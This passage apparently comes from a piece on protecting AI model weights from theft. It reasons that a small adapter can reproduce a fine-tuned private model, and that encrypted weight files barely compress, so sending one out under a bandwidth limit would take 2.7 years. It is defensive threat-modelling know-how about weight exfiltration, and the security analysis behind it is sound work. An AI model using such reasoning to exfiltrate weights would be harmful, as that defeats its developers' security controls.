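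If a company has adapted a public model, an adapter of a few hundred megabytes can be enough to reproduce its private version.

An attacker who steals the key that decrypts the stored weight file could recover the model, but would also need a copy of the encrypted file. Encrypted data barely compresses, so sending that file out under the same limit would take the full 2.7 years.
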